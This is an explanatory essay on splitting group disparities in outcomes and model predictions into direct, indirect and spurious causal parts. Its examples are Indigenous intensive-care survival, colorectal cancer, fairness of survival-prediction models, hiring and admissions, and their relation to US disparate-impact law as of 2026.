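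Longer follow-up does not explain the conflict, because the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were also 11% higher for Indigenous patients. The adjustment for remoteness does not explain it either if living far from a hospital raises the risk of death, because removing that adjustment would then make the Indigenous hazard look even higher. The form of the models could matter more. Secombe and colleagues entered age as a single continuous variable in a Cox model, and the two groups' median ages were 15 years apart. Their hazard ratio also averages over patients differently from the direct part, which is averaged over the Indigenous patients' own mix of ages and illnesses.

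Errors in recording who is Indigenous could also affect the result. When Secombe and colleagues counted anyone whom either the registry or the death index listed as Indigenous, they added 353 people and the hazard ratio rose to 1.45. That figure is probably too high, because the death index contains only people who have died. Still, classifying a few hundred patients differently can change the result substantially. Two analyses of one registry give opposite signs, so the direct advantage needs confirmation before anyone tries to explain it.

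Plečko names two possible hidden confounders of his results, genetic variation and remoteness. Both may be associated with Indigenous status. Genetic variation may also affect susceptibility to disease, and remoteness may also affect both patients' condition on arrival and their survival afterwards. Either could make the direct, indirect and spurious parts unidentifiable. Remoteness is a serious concern, because 52% of Indigenous patients in the 2022 study lived in outer regional or remote areas, compared with 14% of other patients. It is also easier to address than genetic variation. Plečko already uses postcodes for socioeconomic status, so he could derive remoteness from them, as Secombe and colleagues did, and add it to the confounders.

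### Stage at diagnosis in colorectal cancer

Cancer researchers have mostly asked how much of a survival gap would disappear if the groups were alike in one respect, usually how far the cancer had spread at diagnosis. *The role of stage at diagnosis in colorectal cancer black-White survival disparities* (Valeri, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used US registry data on patients diagnosed between 1992 and 2005 and measured survival as restricted mean survival time over five years.

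Black patients lived 4.0 months less than white patients on average (interval 3.2 to 4.6). If Black patients had the same stages at diagnosis as white patients, the estimated gap would be 2.6 months (1.7 to 3.4), or about 35% smaller. The gap would shrink by about 44% for women and 26% for men, and by about half for patients diagnosed after age 65 and 30% for younger patients.

This is an equalising intervention like Jackson and VanderWeele's, so the remaining 2.6 months may include differences in treatment, other illnesses and background.

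As in intensive care, the starting point matters, because survival time is measured from diagnosis. Suppose a patient will die in June 2010 regardless of when the disease is diagnosed. Diagnosis in January 2008 gives a survival time of 29 months, and diagnosis a year later gives 17. Some of the 1.4-month reduction in the survival gap from equalizing stage at diagnosis may therefore reflect earlier diagnosis rather than later death.

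Another analysis, reported in MDedge's *Racial disparities in colon cancer survival mainly driven by tumor stage*, found a similar share on a different scale. Five-year survival differed by 8.3 percentage points between older Black and white patients with matching demographics. Also matching them on the tumour's condition at diagnosis reduced the gap to 5.0 points. Differences also remain within each stage. In data on 323,711 patients, *Stage-Specific Tumoral Gene Expression Profiles of Black and White Patients* reports hazard ratios for Black compared with white patients of 1.11 for localised cancer, 1.06 for regional spread and 1.07 for metastatic disease.

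### Fairness measures for survival predictions

Hospitals also use models that predict how long patients will live or remain free of a disease. Most fairness research on these models compares groups without a causal graph. Pham, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis*, sort the measures by what they require:

- similar predictions for similar patients;
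- similar predicted outcomes in different groups;
- equally good predictions in different groups.

The first requirement is hard to apply to medical images because there is no obvious way to decide when two patients' scans are similar. The second can be unreasonable. Older people die sooner on average, so a model that predicted equal survival for young and old would be useless. Pham and colleagues therefore use the third.

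"Equally good" can mean several things. The concordance index is the probability that the model puts two patients' events in the right order. The Brier score, which *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (2023) also uses, is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Calibration compares predicted with actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the patients with a predicted one-year survival of 80% are alive after a year.

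A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose an accurate model is altered to double every Indigenous patient's predicted hazard. The concordance index within each group does not change, because patients in each group keep the same order. But the model now overstates Indigenous patients' risk, and it may rank an Indigenous patient as more urgent than a sicker non-Indigenous patient.

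Such errors matter when patients compete for limited places in a treatment programme. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the concordance index that conditions on group membership, and recommend it particularly for allocating scarce resources. They apply it to survival models trained on combined data from three cardiovascular studies, and to existing cardiovascular risk models using a large database of US health records.

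### What FairTTE found

Pham and colleagues built a testing framework called FairTTE (fair time-to-event prediction). They trained more than 20,000 models on three sets of medical images, using three kinds of survival model and five methods for reducing unfairness. The table shows the difference between groups in concordance index, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one of the survival models, DeepHit, with none of the five methods applied.

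| Images and predicted event | Age | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, Alzheimer's disease | 7.7 | 15.8 | not tested |
| Eye photographs, late macular degeneration | 2.2 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Chest X-rays, death in hospital | 5.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that gaps are larger for age and race than for sex. That holds for the eye photographs and chest X-rays in this table, but for the brain scans the gap between the sexes is twice the gap between age groups.

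The fairness methods helped in some settings and did harm in others. In the eye photographs, training the model to perform well on its worst-served patients cut the concordance gap by race from 11.1 to about 7 points, while overall concordance fell by 1.4%. In the brain scans, rebalancing the training data reduced the concordance gap by sex by a quarter but increased the gap on another ranking measure from 7 to 34 points. That measure tests whether predictions separate people who have had the event by a given time from those who have not. Across all settings, no method was significantly better than DeepHit at reducing disparities.

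Training first on large collections of other images made predictions more accurate but usually not fairer. Pham and colleagues also corrupted one group's training data. This sometimes narrowed the accuracy gap without helping either group, because predictions got worse for both, and more so for the group whose data was left intact.

Pham and colleagues then measured how the groups differed in their images, event times and censoring rates, and in how strongly the images were related to event times and to censoring. Larger differences tended to go with larger performance gaps. But they note that working out the causal pathways behind these differences requires clinical knowledge, so their results do not divide a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. FairTTE also assumes that censoring is uninformative and that there are no competing events.

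### Splitting a model's predictions

The three-part split can be applied to predictions by treating the predicted survival probability as the outcome. Statistical parity requires the total disparity in predictions between groups to be zero. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) splits that disparity for prediction models in general.

In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) prove that under the standard fairness model, the best possible prediction score for a yes-or-no outcome has the same three parts as the outcome itself. This is because the formula for ψ uses the outcome only through its average for each combination of X, Z and W, and the best score is that average. The same argument works for survival to a chosen time, because the reduction theorem replaces the outcome with the survival probability for each combination. Any difference between the parts for the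 predictions and those for actual survival is therefore disparity that the model has added or removed.

This example uses the hospital's ten-year survival, groups of equal size, and a model that leaves out group membership. For each combination of age and severity, the model predicts the average survival of all patients with that combination. The table gives group x1's survival minus group x0's, in percentage points.

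| Part | Actual survival | Model's predictions | Change made by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −12.7 | 0 | +12.7 |
| Indirect | −5.8 | −7.0 | −1.2 |
| Spurious | +5.6 | +4.8 | −0.8 |
| Total disparity | −12.9 | −2.2 | +10.7 |

The model removes the direct part of the disparity from its predictions, but that part remains in the patients' actual survival. It predicts 34.1% survival for group x1, of whom 28.8% survive, and 36.4% for group x0, of whom 41.7% survive. Comparing concordance within each group would again miss these errors. Severe illness is more common in group x1, so the model attributes some of that group's higher direct risk to severity, which makes its indirect part too large.

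Leaving out X guarantees that the direct part is zero only if all the model's other inputs are in Z and W. An image may contain further clues to a patient's race or sex that the model can use.

An auditor also needs an estimate of actual survival that does not depend on the model being audited. Otherwise the parts of the predicted disparity would automatically match the parts of the actual one, however wrong the model was. The doubly robust estimator avoids this when it is applied to patients who were not used to train the model, because it corrects predictions using those patients' observed outcomes.

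Plečko and Bareinboim compared the effects of race on the COMPAS score with its effects on actual reoffending within two years. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the score but not on reoffending. The indirect effect was smaller for the score than for reoffending, and the spurious effects did not differ significantly between the two.

Turning a prediction into a decision can change the disparity again. Plečko and Bareinboim also split this change by pathway, using the difference between each person's yes-or-no decision and their score. Suppose the hospital had perfectly accurate predictions and offered extra follow-up to every patient with a ten-year survival probability below 50%. All of group x1 but only 60% of group x0 would qualify, a gap of 40 points. If the cut-off were 40% and the predictions stayed the same, 52% of group x1 and 60% of group x0 would qualify, so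 the gap would reverse.

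## From a measured pathway to a judgement of unfairness

A split shows how much of a gap runs along each pathway, but not which pathways are unfair. An indirect part of ten points could come from a sensible job requirement or a pointless barrier, and the data might look the same in both cases. Plečko and Bareinboim take their standard for fairness from US discrimination law.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

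Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. One way to prove it is to show that a similarly situated person from another group would have fared better. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. An employer can defend a practice by showing "business necessity", roughly that the job calls for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*, courts and agencies have also applied the doctrine to age discrimination, lending and housing.

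Plečko and Bareinboim match the direct part with disparate treatment and the indirect and spurious parts with disparate impact. They describe a spectrum of requirements, from the minimum, that the attribute has no direct effect on the outcome, to the strictest, that it has no effect at all. Business necessity determines where a case falls on this spectrum. At Berkeley, for example, they would forbid admissions staff to consider sex but might accept a gap that arises through the choice of department. They add that society may have given women the wrong incentives without the university itself having discriminated.

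### One set of numbers, three verdicts

A hypothetical warehouse company checks applicants' criminal records. In group x0, 10% of applicants have a conviction, compared with 35% in group x1. The company hires 55% of x0 applicants without a conviction and 15% of those with one. For x1, both rates are two percentage points lower. Overall, the company hires 51% of x0 applicants and 39% of x1 applicants. If there are no confounders, the gap of −12 points consists of a direct part of −2 and an indirect part of −10.

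Some convictions are recent and relevant to the job, such as theft from an employer. Suppose 4% of x0 applicants and 10% of x1 applicants have such a conviction, and the remaining convictions are old or irrelevant. Because the company treats all convictions alike, the relevant ones account for 2.4 points of the indirect part and the rest account for 7.6.

| Convictions the company may consider | Acceptable part of the gap | Unacceptable part |
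|---|---|---|
| All | 10 points | 2 points |
| Only recent, relevant ones | 2.4 points | 9.6 points |
| None | 0 points | 12 points |

Every row has the same applicants, hiring rates and causal graph, but the unacceptable part ranges from a sixth of the gap to all of it, depending only on the judgement about convictions.

### The law in 2026

There is now a dispute over which row US law supports. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, has set out a three-step test since Congress amended it in 1991. A worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

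In June 2026 the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. It accepts disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that background checks are job-related. This position corresponds to the first row of the table. The middle row is closer to the EEOC's 2012 guidance that employers consider the offence, the time since it and the nature of the job. The EEOC voted to rescind that guidance on 28 October 2026.

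The statute has not changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC. The National Law Review reported in August that no court had yet considered the opinion's reading of the law, and that employees could still bring disparate impact claims in federal court. Many states also have civil rights laws under which employees or state agencies can sue.

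However, federal enforcement is shrinking. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In January the housing department proposed to drop its own disparate impact test and leave the matter to the courts, as Lehman (2026) describes in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

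### Where the match with the law is loose

Even if the law were settled, the split would match it only roughly. Disparate treatment depends on why somebody acted, whereas the direct part includes every influence that does not pass through the recorded mediators. In the Australian intensive care data, the direct part favoured Indigenous patients, possibly because of who reaches intensive care, which would not be disparate treatment of anyone else. The effect of intentional discrimination can also appear in the indirect part, as it would if the warehouse company introduced its conviction check to keep out group x1.

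Disparate impact law concerns the effects of a practice, whereas the indirect part measures the effect of group membership through the mediators. In the warehouse example, dropping the check would leave a gap of only 2 points if the employer otherwise treated applicants as before, but real employers may not. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after new laws removed the question about convictions from application forms. At employers that had asked the question, white applicants' lead in callbacks grew from 7% to 43%. Some employers had apparently begun to use race as a substitute for the missing record, so blocking the indirect path increased the direct effect of race.

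The law also doesn't distinguish between indirect and spurious parts. If a practice disadvantages a group because its members are younger, it has a disparate impact whether or not membership causes the difference in age. Business necessity applies to practices, not variables, so a conviction check may be justified for one job and not for another. The worker's final step is to show that a less discriminatory practice would be equally useful, which requires a comparison that no split of the existing gap provides. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) reverses this step, stating that the plaintiff must show that no such practice exists.

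Outside employment, the match may not hold at all. Title VI of the same act covers race discrimination in federally funded programmes, which include most hospitals and universities. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that it forbids only intentional discrimination. On that reading, the hospital's indirect part of 4.5 points would raise no question under Title VI, even if the illness behind it was avoidable.

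### Does race have a separable effect?

The graph represents race or sex and their supposed effects as separate variables. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues against this separation in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She and the philosopher Lily Hu develop the argument in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

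A cause is separate from its effect, so a feature that partly defines a thing is not an effect of being that thing. Moving diagonally, for example, is part of what makes a chess piece a bishop, so it makes no sense to ask what a bishop would be worth if it moved like a rook. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the "effects" of sex are likewise part of sex as a social status. At Berkeley, the expectation that women will study certain subjects is part of what being a woman means in that society, so an arrow from sex to department misdescribes the relation.

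Their technical criticism is of modularity, the assumption that one can change one function in a causal model without changing the others. The mixed value ψ(1,0,0) depends on this assumption. For race, the value might represent how an employer would treat a Black applicant whose schooling, neighbourhood and criminal record were all what they would have been for a white applicant. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this comparison removes much of what gives race its social meaning, and with it the reason racial discrimination is a distinctive wrong.

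The objection doesn't change the calculation that the warehouse company would hire 49% of group x0 at group x1's rates. The dispute is over whether the missing two points are a "direct effect of race". The objection is hard to apply because it needs a boundary between what is part of race and what is only associated with it. If everything associated with race were part of race, nobody could lose a job *because of* race, since unemployment is associated with race too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim only that some features are constitutive, and propose drawing diagrams of those constitutive relations instead of causal graphs. But deciding whether a criminal record belongs in such a diagram takes as much judgement as deciding where to put it in a causal graph.

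### What the replies give up

One reply is to study race as a decision-maker perceives it. In experiments with names on résumés, the cause is well defined and close to what disparate treatment law covers. But such experiments cover only one decision at one moment, so they leave out any earlier effects of group membership on the applicant's schooling or criminal record. Nobody can run one on deaths already in a hospital registry. The objection also still partly applies, because a name suggests a race only through its social associations, which may include class, and the experimenter has to decide which of these to hold constant.

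In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014), Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson interpret the adjusted race coefficient as the gap that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some other variable, such as childhood socioeconomic status. This interpretation doesn't require a hypothetical change to race. Jackson and VanderWeele's wage study takes the same approach. For the warehouse, the claim would be that if group x1 had the conviction rates of group x0, the company would hire 49% of group x1 instead of 39%.

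The direct effect disappears. The remaining two points may come from discrimination, unrecorded qualifications or both, so they are weak evidence of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could also reply that equalising enough of these variables would change what race means.

Plečko and Bareinboim instead defend the graph as an explicit model that others can challenge. They want experts in the field, social scientists and policymakers to help build it, and they argue that formal language makes its assumptions easier to scrutinise. That is an advantage, but people who reject the graph need not accept the results, and data cannot settle the disagreement because the standard fairness model fits any data. A causal graph also has no symbol for "is part of", so people who argue only about its arrows cannot express Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim.

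Equalising the mediators seems the safest interpretation of the intensive care results, because it is much clearer what it would mean for the two groups to arrive equally ill than for an Indigenous patient to become non-Indigenous on arrival. Estimating the result still requires that no hidden cause affects both illness and survival.

### When a regulator enforces the criteria

Measuring the effect along a pathway is different from requiring decisions to have no effect along it. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan et al., 2022) proves that such requirements almost always produce "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer the same feasible alternative.

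Suppose a university has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group x0 and 20 in group x1 have high scores. If admitted, 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers would graduate. A regulator requires that each applicant's chance of admission equal the average chance they would have had as a member of the other group, counting every causal path. Suppose also that any applicant, whatever their score, might have had either a high or a low score in the other group.

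Each applicant's chance must then be an average of the chances of high and low scorers in the other group. That is possible for everyone only if all the chances are equal, so the university has to admit applicants by lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one prominent definition of causal fairness.

| Policy | Admitted from x0 | Admitted from x1 | Expected graduates |
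|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 50 | 66 |
| Best 50 from each group | 50 | 50 | 78 |
| Best scores, ignoring group | 67 | 33 | 82 |

Choosing the best 50 from each group gives the same diversity as the lottery and 12 more graduates. Anyone who wants more graduates will prefer it, however much they care about diversity.

The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants within each group are better and which are worth admitting, though they may disagree about the value of diversity. It also assumes that applicants' qualifications vary smoothly enough to avoid ties, and "almost always" allows for specially constructed exceptions. The stakeholders do not include the applicants, and low scorers in both groups may well prefer the lottery because it gives them a better chance.

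The preferred alternative sets a separate threshold for each group, as Nilforoshan and colleagues show efficient policies do. In the example, some low scorers from x1 get in while some high scorers from x0 do not. The direct part would be +25 points in favour of x1, cancelling an indirect part of −25. If the groups were racial, a US university could not openly adopt this policy after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions. Its best remaining option might be to ignore group membership, which would produce 82 graduates but admit only 33 people from x1. Someone who cares strongly about diversity could prefer the lottery to that, so if the law rules out separate thresholds, the lottery is no longer worse for every stakeholder.

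The theorem also covers only preferences about who gets in. It does not apply to people who think it is wrong in itself for race to influence a decision, as many supporters of causal criteria presumably do.

A regulator can also limit the cost by disallowing only some pathways. Plecko and Bareinboim propose to measure how much predictive accuracy is lost by removing each one, and to divide the reduction in the disparity by that loss. Suppose two groups are equally large and an employer predicts job performance from group and a test score:

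test score = 2·X + noise with variance 1

performance = 2·X + test score + noise

The gap in predicted performance is 4 points, half direct and half indirect. Removing the direct effect from a linear prediction raises the average squared error by 1. Removing the indirect effect as well means ignoring the test, which raises the error by another 4. Each step closes 2 points of the gap, but the second raises the error four times as much. If the indirect effect is removed first, the error rises by 2 at that step and by 3 when the direct effect is removed. Because the increases depend on the order, Plecko and Bareinboim average over the possible orders. On several real datasets, they find that fairness and accuracy nearly always conflict.

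Whether lost accuracy matters depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts "performance" as rated by supervisors who undervalue one group, part of the lost accuracy is accuracy in reproducing their bias.

### Choosing a scale

Suppose the hospital's one-year death rates for the two groups fall from 10.5% and 16.2% to 5% and 8%. The difference shrinks from 5.7 percentage points to 3, but the ratio rises from 1.54 to 1.6. Whether the hospital has become fairer depends on which matters more, the number of extra deaths or one group's risk relative to the other's. Sam Harper, Nicholas King and colleagues argue in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (2010) that such choices are never purely technical.

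A descriptive study can report both measures, but a rule with a cut-off usually has to use just one. The federal hiring guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC now wants to withdraw, use a ratio. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another fails this test, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. One that hires 98% and 90% passes, although it rejects the second group five times as often. If the rule instead limited the difference to 5 percentage points, the first employer would pass and the second would fail.

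The warehouse company fails the four-fifths test, since 39% is 0.76 times 51%. If its use of convictions is acceptable and the comparison includes only the direct part, the ratio is 49% to 51%, or 0.96, and the company passes. It would also fail a 5-point limit on the whole gap and pass it on the direct part, so here the judgement about convictions matters more than the choice between a ratio and a difference.
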